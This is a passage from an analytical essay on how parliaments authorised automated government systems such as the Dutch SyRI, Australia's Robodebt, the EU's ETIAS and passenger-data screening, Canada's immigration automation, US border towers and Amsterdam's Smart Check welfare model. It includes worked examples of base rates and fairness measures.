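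The court ruled that Article 65 and the SyRI chapter of the decree had no binding effect. It left in place Article 64, which lets agencies share data in partnerships without SyRI. The ministry had planned to evaluate SyRI in 2020 and report to parliament, but the judgment came in February of that year.

The judges did not rule on whether members had understood SyRI, and they acknowledged that the legislature had paid attention to the right to private life. But the members who let the bill through in 2013 had less information than the court, which heard both sides in detail over almost two years and still could not establish how people ended up on the list.

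### The next data-sharing act

In April 2020, less than three months after the judgment, the government sent the House a new bill on data processing by partnerships, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS). The Council of State had given its advice on the bill the previous November, before the court ruled (Raad van State, 2020). The act covers partnerships that fight organised crime and money laundering, which are made up of public bodies and in some cases private ones such as banks, so it is a successor to SyRI more in technique than in subject.

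The House passed the bill by a wide margin in 2020, and in January 2021 rejected a motion asking the government to withdraw it. The Senate took much longer and asked the data protection authority and the Council of State for further advice. Both criticized the bill.

The main dispute was about Articles 3.1 to 3.3, which let the government add new partnerships by decree. The Tweede Kamer's *Reactie op nadere adviezen Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* records a short debate on this in 2023. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the liberal party D66, called the act a "super-SyRI" and said these articles gave public bodies a blank cheque. Dilan Yeşilgöz, the justice minister, promised not to bring the articles into force and to return to the House with separate legislation. Dekker-Abdulaziz asked why she did not just delete them, and proposed that parliament see any decree creating an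 urgent partnership before it took effect. The minister opposed this because waiting for parliament would defeat the purpose of an urgent procedure, and suggested that members might look at such a decree afterwards.

That argument is fair in a real emergency. But accepting it would also put parliament in the same position as the social affairs committee in October 2014, which was asking about a decree that already applied. Later in 2023 the government introduced a bill to secure parliament's involvement when it designates further partnerships. Raad van State (2023) had advised on the bill in July.

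The Senate passed the WGS in mid-2024, with D66's support. According to Computable, a Dutch IT news site, Yeşilgöz overcame the party's doubts. She assured senators that there would be no self-learning algorithms or artificial intelligence and that a human would always be involved in reaching the result. The act came into force on 1 March 2025.

Senators did better than their predecessors had in 2013, because they asked which technique the partnerships would use and got an answer before they voted. But a minister's assurance in a debate doesn't bind her successors, just as the 2013 assurance about special data didn't bind the drafters of the SyRI decree.

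### Robodebt, a scheme without a statute

The Dutch parliament passed a law that did not include the decision rule. Australia's parliament wrote a decision rule into law, but the government used a different one.

Robodebt is the nickname of a scheme under which the Australian government claimed debts from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. No act of parliament authorised its method. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

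Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount of an unemployment payment depended on what the person earned each fortnight. A separate act let the department use computer programs to make decisions under social security law. Parliament had therefore accepted automation in general, but the programs still had to apply the fortnightly rule.

For most of the years it wanted to check, the department had annual earnings totals from the tax office but not fortnightly earnings. Robodebt's software divided the total by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, often years later. People who did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, could receive a debt calculated from the average.

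Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. The tax office reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| On benefits? | No | Yes |
| Earnings the person reported | None required | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

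The person has reported everything correctly but appears to have concealed A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. In late 2016 a single unemployed person received about A$529 a fortnight. The income test ignored the first A$104 of earnings, then deducted 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. For imaginary earnings of A$1,000, the deduction is A$75 plus A$447.60, or A$522.60, nearly the whole payment. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$6,793.80 for someone who owes nothing.

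The mistake does not cancel out over the year. In the first half the average understates the person's income, but they were not receiving a benefit then, so there is nothing to correct in their favour. Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and people on unemployment benefits are especially unlikely to have done so. A member of parliament who knew that the department was averaging annual income and that the law assessed income by the fortnight could have spotted the problem quickly, without any technical knowledge.

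### Who knew about the averaging

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, sent Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, a briefing that mentioned that the law would need to change.

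A few weeks later the proposal went to cabinet, and by then the paperwork indicated that no legislation was necessary, although the method had not changed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to make sure that cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. He rejected the findings. Because the papers no longer identified a need for legislation, the government had no reason to bring parliament a bill, and the scheme appeared in the May 2015 budget as a savings measure.

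Parliament did vote on a closely related measure. In September 2016, while the department was sharply increasing the number of letters it sent, both houses passed a large package of budget savings that, among many other things, removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. This made it easier to collect old debts at a time when few members can have known how the department was calculating new ones.

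After that, parliament had several chances to learn the truth. Complaints from recipients led to a Senate inquiry, and in June 2017 the committee recommended suspending the scheme until the department had dealt with its unfairness, but the government kept it going. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, also investigated that year, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the office. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, his reasoning had little effect on other cases.

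In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. That November the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded a case in the Federal Court. When a second Senate inquiry asked for the legal advice, ministers refused to hand it over, claiming public interest immunity. Dutch ministers had withheld papers in the childcare case on a different ground, "personal opinions on policy", with much the same effect on members.

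In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and settled a class action for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

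The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. From 2013 to 2015, its agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and penalize them, often without human review. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated cases and found no fraud in about 93% of them.

Robodebt suggests that better technical understanding in parliament would not have been enough. The software was simple and the statute was clear. Members mainly lacked a fact about the government's conduct, which several officials knew and did not pass on. With SyRI, even a complete and honest briefing from the ministry's project leader would not have explained how the model chose people.

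### Australia after the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with plain-language explanations for the public and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government responded favourably in November 2023, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on what the framework should contain.

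Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they feed into computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. They will also have to list the kinds of decisions these programs are used for. This duty would have helped a senator in 2016 find out that the department used software to raise debts. It would probably not have revealed the averaging, because it covers the data and the type of decision but not the rule that connects them.

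Parliament has also kept approving systems before their rules exist. In August 2024 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for the support of disabled Australians. Under the amended act, an assessor establishes a person's needs, and the agency then calculates a budget using a method that the government sets in delegated legislation. Members knew there would be a method, but they could not yet work out from the bill what any particular person would receive.

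## How did automated border systems get their legal authority?

The European Union authorised automated border checks through separate laws on travel permits and airline passenger data, and its parliament spent years on them. Canada and the United States used short provisions in budget bills that became law within weeks. None of these legislatures voted on the rule a computer uses to pick people out, but the EU laws limit that rule far more tightly.

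The most detailed of these laws is Regulation 2018/1240, which set up ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System. People who do not need a visa to visit the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders, will have to apply to ETIAS online before they travel. In 2016, about 1.4 billion people from around 60 countries could visit without a visa, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)731* (2016).

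### What happens to an application

1. The applicant gives identity and passport details, an address, a level of education and a type of job. The form also asks about serious criminal convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country.
2. The central system compares these details with EU police, border, visa and asylum databases and with two Interpol databases. It looks for such things as a stolen passport, an earlier overstay or a refused visa.
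3. It compares the details with a watchlist. Europol (the EU police agency) and the member states list people whom they suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, or whom they have reasonable grounds to believe will commit them.
4. It applies the "screening rules", which compare the applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with a set of risk indicators.
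5. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation without any human involvement. If something does, the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, has 12 hours to check that the data really correspond. An official in one of the member states then decides.

A match with a database usually concerns something on record about the applicant. For example, officials must refuse someone whose passport is listed as stolen in the EU's own police database. A match with a risk indicator shows only that the applicant resembles other people who caused problems. Officials may not refuse anyone automatically on that basis and must assess each applicant individually.

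The Commission expected the system to approve more than 95% of applications automatically. The Central Unit would clear another 3 to 4%, and national officials would decide the remaining 1 to 2%. If 30 million people applied, they would handle between 300,000 and 600,000 applications. The Commission based its 95% estimate on the experience of the United States, Canada and Australia, before anyone had written an ETIAS risk indicator. Members therefore had a forecast of the workload, but no estimate of how many innocent travellers the indicators would flag.

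### Who decides what counts as a risk

Article 33 defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". It appears in *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, the chapter of the regulation that divides the work of defining a risk among several bodies:

- Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, fixed the kinds of data an indicator may use. They ruled out indicators based solely on sex or age, and any based on information that reveals such things as race, religion, political opinions or disability.
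- The Commission further defines the risks in a delegated act, a form of delegated legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within a few months.
- The Commission then specifies the risks in an implementing act, which needs the backing of a committee of national officials. Parliament has no veto. The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months.
- The Central Unit writes the indicators themselves, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states and Europol. No legislature votes on them.

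The 2021 delegated act mainly describes a method for identifying risks, rather than specifying who is risky. According to the European Commission's explanation, analysts study statistics and reports to produce "sets of characteristics of specific groups of travellers" associated with the risks. The specific risks are identified by interpreting these sets, and the indicators are based on those risks. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the act, and it entered into force, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

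In 2018 nobody could have told members which travellers the indicators would pick out, because much of the evidence did not exist yet. Under Article 33, the Commission must use statistics from the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database of border crossings by non-EU visitors, to find groups with "abnormal rates" of overstaying. The EES only started operating in October 2025.

The regulation also gives no figure for "abnormal", just as the SyRI statute gave none for "increased risk". Suppose that 1% of all visa-free visitors overstay, but 3% of men under 30 from a certain city do. Officials could reasonably build an indicator on that threefold difference. If 10,000 such men apply, the system holds back all of them, although 9,700 would have gone home on time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021), an independent authority that advises the EU institutions, sensibly asked for indicators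 that wrongly identify as few people as possible, but it didn't set a limit either.

ETIAS is a rule-based system, but officials derive its conditions from past data. The regulation lets the Commission include ETIAS's own refusal statistics in that data, so officials could keep selecting the same groups, as the Dutch Benefits department did with its childcare model.

### The missing impact assessment

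The European Commission published its ETIAS proposal on 16 November 2016 without an impact assessment. Under the heading "Impact assessment" in its memorandum, the Commission wrote only one sentence, stating that the proposal is based on a feasibility study conducted between June and October of that year. The consultancy PwC wrote the study's final report, *Feasibility Study for a European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)* (2016), which has the same date as the proposal.

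A feasibility study can show that a system is buildable and what it would cost, but it need not compare the system with doing nothing or work out whom it may harm. The European Commission knew how to do that fuller assessment, because it had published the *Impact Assessment Report on the establishment of an EU Entry Exit System* (2016) for the sister system seven months earlier. In 2011 the Commission had also examined four options for an EU travel authorisation and found that conditions did not justify building one.

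In March 2017, the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Opinion 3/2017* (2017) objected that without a data protection impact assessment, which it called "a fundamental prerequisite", nobody could fully judge whether ETIAS was necessary and proportionate. The Commission had consulted the EDPS informally before publishing the proposal, but the deadline was too tight for the EDPS to contribute meaningfully.

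The opinion was most critical of the screening rules:

- They might be unnecessary, since the system would already search several databases and a watchlist, which are more reliable than "a non-transparent profile created by an algorithm".
- Nationality and place of residence, especially in combination, can reveal a person's likely ethnic origin. A ban on using ethnic origin directly would therefore not prevent discrimination.
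- The officials who check a match might not understand why the system had flagged the person. They could confirm that the applicant fitted the profile but would have no means of judging whether the profile made sense.
- An applicant who appeals needs to understand the reason for the refusal, and so does the body that hears the appeal.

I think the third objection is the most serious because the law relies on human review to make the profiling acceptable. The adopted regulation requires an official to assess each risk individually and record a justification, but the Central Unit, which acts first, still checks only whether the data match an indicator.

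Parliament tried to make up for the missing assessment by asking the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency for advice. The agency delivered *The impact on fundamental rights of the proposed Regulation* (2017) in summer 2017, a year before the vote.

### What Parliament changed

The final text differs from the Commission's proposal in ways that matter to applicants:

- The proposal described the screening rules as an algorithm for "comparison" between applications and risk indicators. The supervisor wanted the law to call this profiling, and the regulation does.
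- The regulation defines security risk and illegal immigration risk, which the proposal had left undefined. The definitions are broad. A security risk, for instance, includes a threat to any member state's "international relations".
- The proposal would have asked applicants about their health. The regulation doesn't, although it keeps "high epidemic risk" as a ground for screening.
- Questions about criminal convictions cover a list of serious offences, where the proposal had covered any offence.
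- The list of characteristics that indicators may not be based on is longer. It now includes language, property, birth and disability.
- An authorisation lasts three years instead of five.

Parliament's negotiators worked out this text with the governments behind closed doors, so it's hard to know who insisted on what, but the history of one change is clear. In October 2017 Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed an independent ethics board, which according to the European Parliament's *European travel information and authorisation system (ETIAS)* would regularly audit how applications were processed. The regulation instead provides for a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which appraises the screening rules and makes recommendations but can't stop the Central Unit from using an indicator.

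Opponents had a real chance to reject the bill in committee. Parltrack's *Activities of Jan Philipp ALBRECHT related to 2016/0357A(COD)* lists 174 committee amendments under the name of Albrecht, a German Green, including one to reject the whole proposal. The Council of the EU (2018) reports that when the bill reached the full chamber, the lead member, Kinga Gál, presented a compromise that the negotiators had already agreed informally. Nobody tabled any other changes, so members could only accept or reject it.

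The European Parliament debated the ETIAS regulation on 4 July 2018 and voted the next day. Its *European travel information and authorisation system (ETIAS)* (2018) records 494 votes in favour, 115 against and 30 abstentions. The Council then adopted the regulation by written procedure on 5 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2018).

This was more careful work than the approval of SyRI, which passed without debate. Members knew that they were voting for profiling, which data it would use, and which grounds were off limits. They also had access to a detailed expert criticism. But they approved only a procedure for choosing whom to flag, and the choice itself came later.

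### Eight years on, still not running

Nobody has yet had to apply for an ETIAS authorisation. The Commission had planned to launch the system in the last quarter of 2026 and make the permit compulsory in early 2027. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the Commission postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026. The Commission told the British consumer organisation Which? that it had not set a new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). There was still no date in mid-October, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributed the delay to the Entry/Exit System. Frontex and a travel agents' association found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at would-be applicants.

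The fee shows how much a detail can change after a vote. Members approved €7, but the regulation lets the Commission change the amount by delegated act, and travellers will now pay €20. A change to a risk indicator will be much harder to notice than a higher fee, which will appear on travellers' bank statements.

Voters have elected a new European Parliament twice since it approved ETIAS in 2018, so many of the members who approved the system will have left before it flags anyone. In theory, the delay gives current members an unusual chance to tighten the screening rules before the system affects any travellers.

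The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, may not help travellers for some time. Under Article 111 of the text adopted in 2024, operators of the EU's large border and police databases, including ETIAS, have until 31 December 2030 to make AI components comply if those components are in service before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS starts later than August 2027, it will not get this extra time.

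The act may not cover the screening rules. Its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written solely by people. The Central Unit could argue that its indicators fit that description, even though officials base them on statistical correlations. If that argument succeeded, the ETIAS regulation and general data protection law would have to provide all the safeguards.

### Passenger data

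The EU already screens air passengers. Directive 2016/681 requires airlines to send national authorities the Passenger Name Record (PNR), the airline's file on a booking, for everyone on flights into or out of the EU. The directive lists 19 categories of data, including names, contact and payment details, the itinerary, the seat, the luggage, fellow travellers and "general remarks". Countries may extend the collection to flights within the EU. Authorities keep the data for five years and mask the identifying details after six months.

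Each country's passenger information unit can automatically check passengers against police databases and against "pre-determined criteria", which describe suspicious patterns, such as a certain route combined with a late cash booking. The directive requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and forbids basing them on race, religion, health and similar characteristics. An official must review every match. The units set the criteria themselves and do not publish them.

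Members had more than five years to consider this law. The Commission proposed it in February 2011, and Parliament's civil liberties committee rejected it in April 2013 by 30 votes to 25. Governments revived it after the terrorist attacks in Paris in January and November 2015, and Parliament passed it on 14 April 2016 with 461 votes in favour, 179 against and 9 abstentions. The long debate produced safeguards, such as a data protection officer in every unit. It also shows that events can change members' votes without changing what they know about a system, because the attacks made the law's purpose more urgent but provided no evidence about how often the software would be wrong.

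The directive required the Commission to review it after a few years, and the review, published in 2020, supplied that evidence. In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers. Officials reviewed the matches and passed on those for 0.11% of passengers. The EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the directive in 2022 but interpreted it narrowly, concluded that at least five in six matches had been wrong.

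Early German results were far worse. In the first seven months, the system there produced about 94,000 matches, and officials confirmed 277 of them.

A large share of these errors occurred because booking records often lack a date of birth, so people with common names match somebody else's police record. A member who had asked to see an ordinary booking record before the vote could have predicted the problem. This case is closer to Robodebt than to SyRI because the crucial fact was simple and available at the time.

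These figures cover passengers the software flagged, and officials removed most of the errors before the police acted. But officials had to look more closely at thousands of people's travel records to review the matches, which was itself an intrusion on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Canada's clause

Canada authorized automated immigration decisions in a single clause of the Economic Action Plan 2015 Act, No. 1, which carried out parts of that year's budget. The clause added a part on "electronic administration" to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. Section 186.1 provides that "an electronic system, including an automated system, may be used" to make decisions under the act. The minister can use such a system directly, and immigration officers can use any system the minister makes available.

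The clause begins with "for greater certainty", which Canadian drafters use for provisions they regard as clarifications. It covers every kind of immigration decision, from a tourist visa to a refusal of permanent residence. It doesn't mention data, accuracy, human review or notice to the applicant.

The government introduced the bill on 7 May 2015, and it became law on 23 June. The clause seems to have had almost no debate of its own. The bill also dealt with family taxes, savings accounts, public servants' sick leave and the destruction of old gun registry records, and the opposition concentrated on those. Among the immigration measures, a plan to collect fingerprints and photographs from many more applicants was easier to notice. A member who noticed section 186.1 could easily have taken it for permission to replace paper forms.

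The immigration department later used it for more than that. In 2018 it began sorting visitor visa applications from China and India with models based on past decisions. The models automatically approve the eligibility of straightforward applications. Officers decide the rest, and still check every applicant for security problems and criminal records. In 2022 the department extended the method to visitor visa applications from all countries.

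The department defends its models by saying they never refuse anybody or recommend a refusal. That is an important limit, but Parliament didn't set it, and the clause already permits automated refusals. Applicants whom the model doesn't approve may wait longer, and an officer could still refuse them. Any bias in past decisions can also carry over, by keeping some groups from getting faster approval.

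The department also uses Chinook, a tool that displays many applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write refusal notes. It contains no learned model, and the department doesn't regard it as automated decision-making. But it affects how long an officer looks at a file, and the 2015 vote didn't settle anything about such tools.

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued binding rules on automated decisions. Its directive took effect in 2019 and requires departments to assess the impact of automated systems. Cabinet can change it without a vote in Parliament.

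### Towers on the American border

In the United States, Congress provided for automation by attaching a condition to funding. The budget reconciliation act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gives Customs and Border Protection (CBP) about $6.2 billion for various border technologies. CBP may not spend any of this money on surveillance towers along the Mexican or Canadian border unless it has tested the towers and accepted that they deliver "autonomous" capabilities.

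Section 90004 defines an autonomous tower as a system designed to apply "artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or other algorithms". The system must "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" and be able to "make operational adjustments without the active engagement of personnel" and without "continuous human command or control".

Such a tower has cameras and radar. Its software detects movement, classifies the source as a person, a vehicle or an animal, and tracks it while alerting an agent, who decides whether to investigate. The towers therefore affect individuals less directly than a visa system does, although they monitor everyone in range, including people who live near the border.

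The Canadian clause permits automation, and the American one effectively requires it for new towers bought with this money. The American definition is also more informative than anything in the Canadian text, and a member of Congress who read it would know roughly what the machines do. But Congress required the towers to detect things "accurately" without stating how accurately, and left the test to the agency that buys them. It also didn't define "item of interest" or "operational adjustment".

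CBP had been trying out such towers since 2018 and had around 300 by 2024, but much of the experience with them belonged to one supplier, the defence company Anduril. The news site The Intercept reported in 2025 that the condition appeared to favour Anduril over its competitors. Congress may have had good reasons to prefer a system that already worked, but a definition like this can also decide who gets the contract.

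Reconciliation is a procedure for budget bills that limits debate in the Senate and lets a simple majority pass them. The responsible House committee approved its part of the bill in late April 2025, and the full House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May. The Senate then took up a new version of about 940 pages, which its leaders released only days before the vote on 1 July. The House accepted that version 218 to 214 on 3 July.

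Some members voted for the bill without reading all of it. Another AI provision in the House version would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about this provision and would have voted against the bill if she had. After the provision attracted attention, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The tower provision received far less scrutiny and stayed in the bill.

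### How the four compare

| | What members settled | What they left for later | How long they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETIAS | Types of data, databases, forbidden grounds, a human decision after a match | The risks and the indicators | About 20 months |
| Passenger data | Types of data, two kinds of comparison, forbidden grounds, human review | The criteria | More than five years |
| Canada | Permission to use automated systems | Everything else, including whether a person reviews the result | Under seven weeks |
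| US towers | The money, and a definition of what the towers must do | The accuracy required and how to test it | About ten weeks from the committee stage |

Members who had more time wrote more limits into the law. The type of bill probably also mattered. A civil liberties committee led on both EU laws, whereas the North American provisions were tiny parts of bills that members judged mainly on taxes and spending. Rejecting section 186.1 would have required a majority to amend the budget.

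Governments had reasons for leaving so much open. The Commission wanted to close what Dimitris Avramopoulos, then the commissioner for migration, called an "information gap" on visa-free travellers. In *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the EP Plenary session*, Avramopoulos (2018) told members the day before the vote that migration and security were citizens' top concerns. Patterns of overstaying and smuggling change, so the regulation requires a review every six months. A new regulation took almost two years, so an indicator written into the text would have been out of date before it applied. Canada's reason was the growing number of applications, and officials in the United States wanted to watch more of the border with fewer agents.

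That is a convincing argument against putting the indicators in the statute, but it doesn't explain why Parliament left out the share of innocent travellers it would accept being flagged, which doesn't need to change every six months. Members could have set a ceiling on that share and let the Central Unit choose any indicators that kept it below the ceiling.

There is also a good case for secrecy, and it's stronger for ETIAS than it was for SyRI because applicants report their own education and occupation. If the Central Unit announced that it was suspicious of people with only primary education, some of them would misstate their education. Similarly, a smuggler who knew which booking patterns the passenger criteria flagged could book differently.

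As the EDPS pointed out, a refused traveller who doesn't know which indicator was involved can hardly show that it was wrong. The risk that applicants would evade the indicators is a reason to keep them from applicants, but not from legislators. Parliaments already let selected members see classified intelligence, and the ETIAS regulation could have given a small committee similar access to the indicators.

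## How much of a system's behaviour can be known before the vote?

Members can learn a good deal about a system that officials have already built and tested, but very little about one that a bill would only give them the power to create. Even good test results can mislead members, because the system may behave differently once officials use it on real applicants. A committee with access to the ETIAS indicators, for instance, could see whom the system picks out but not how often it is wrong. The committee would need a few figures and some simple arithmetic to work that out.

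### Two systems under one sentence

Suppose a statute lets a ministry use "automated risk analysis" to detect benefit fraud. Of 100,000 claimants, 2% are committing fraud. With a low threshold, the system flags 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of everybody else. With a higher threshold, it flags 60% and 5%.

| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Fraudsters missed | 400 | 800 |
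| Innocent people flagged | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 20% |

When 2% of claimants commit fraud, a system that catches 80% of it can still be wrong about six in seven of the people it flags. Innocent claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false flags. If 10% of claimants were committing fraud, 47% of the people the system flagged at the same threshold would be guilty. Suppliers are most likely to advertise the share of fraud a system catches, but a member also needs to know how common fraud is and how often the system flags innocent people.

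Both versions comply with the statute. Choosing the low threshold means investigating 4,900 more innocent people, about twelve for every additional fraudster, to catch 400 more fraudsters. Whether that is worth it is a political question that members can answer without knowing anything about software.

Members could have written limits into the law, such as a maximum share of innocent claimants flagged, a minimum share of flags that must be right, or a cap on investigations per year. But these numbers depend on each other. If the law required the system to catch 80% of fraud and be right half the time, the system could flag only 1,600 innocent people, or 1.6% of all innocent claimants. Perhaps no available software can do that, and members would need test results to find out.

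A limit is also useless if nobody can measure compliance. The ministry finds fraud only among people it checks, so to learn how much it misses it would have to check unflagged people at random. At the low threshold, only 400 of the 88,600 unflagged claimants are fraudsters. A random sample of 1,000 would contain four or five of them, so the ministry would investigate about 995 innocent people to get a very rough estimate. The share of flags that are right is much easier to measure, because the ministry only has to count how its investigations end. It is probably the most practical number for a statute, although it falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the system is no worse.

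Departments can forecast some of these figures. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a programme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. Incorrect claims include honest mistakes, so the share of fraud must be lower. DWP had also expected to save £525 million over three years and saved an estimated £581 million. A parliament could have debated forecasts this close to the results.

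### What changes after the vote

Figures that are correct on the day of the vote can go out of date in several ways. The simplest is that officials change the threshold, perhaps because they have hired more investigators or because a minister has promised savings. In the example above, lowering the threshold doubles the number of innocent people flagged, without any change to the law or the software.

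Staff may also retrain the model. DWP uses a learned model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that new claimants later pay back. It retrains the model if performance drops significantly or if a fairness check finds statistical disparities, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Retraining is sensible in these cases, but it gives the model a different decision rule under the same name. A person still decides when to retrain it. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems, which can change without such a decision, for screening air passengers.

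The data can change too. Officials may connect a new source, and the model may then flag people it used to pass. The data can also change by accident. If a city rewords the savings question on its application form, people will answer differently, and the model will treat the new answers as if they meant the same as the old ones.

Feedback from the system's own choices is harder to notice. Two districts might each have 10,000 claimants, 2% of whom commit fraud. Investigators check 1,000 people in the first and find 20 fraudsters, and check 200 in the second and find 4. If the designers treat everyone who was never checked as honest, the first district seems to have five times as much fraud. The retrained model sends even more investigators there, they find more fraud, and the next version looks better justified than the last. Random checks in both districts would reveal the mistake. To counter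 human bias, DWP mixes control-group cases in with the high-risk ones it sends to staff. If it picks the control group at random, it can also use the results to correct for this feedback.

A supplier may update software it runs for a department. Unless the contract requires notice and a new test, even officials may not know that the system they described to parliament has changed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

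Amsterdam tested a welfare model unusually thoroughly before using it, and the model still behaved differently in practice. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, is the main article from a joint investigation that MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published in June 2025. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on applicants' data itself.

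When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 officials started designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. They wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main goal was to spare people debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back.

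The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that calculates each feature's contribution to the score separately, so staff can see which features raised it. The model used 15 features, such as whether the applicant had received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

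According to Lighthouse Reports' account of the technical analysis, more than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained mostly on suspicious cases will greatly overestimate how many ordinary applicants warrant investigation. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

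#### Choosing what "fair" means

The designers had to turn fairness into a number, and they could choose among several. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
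| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

In the first three rows, the model is harsher on people without Dutch nationality. In the last row, Dutch applicants fare worse, because a flag on one of them was more often a mistake. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot score equally for both groups on all four measures, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most.

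Amsterdam officials chose the second row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Their choice is reasonable, but a city council could have debated it without knowing how the model worked.

#### Testing and correcting the model

Officials ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were more likely than women.

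The team also tested the caseworkers, which authorities rarely do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team weighted the past cases differently in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western background and suspicion, and the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the correction greatly widened the gap in the last row of the table and increased the model's bias against parents. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

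#### Who had a say

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Officials first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. In response, officials dropped age and some other features but went ahead with the project.

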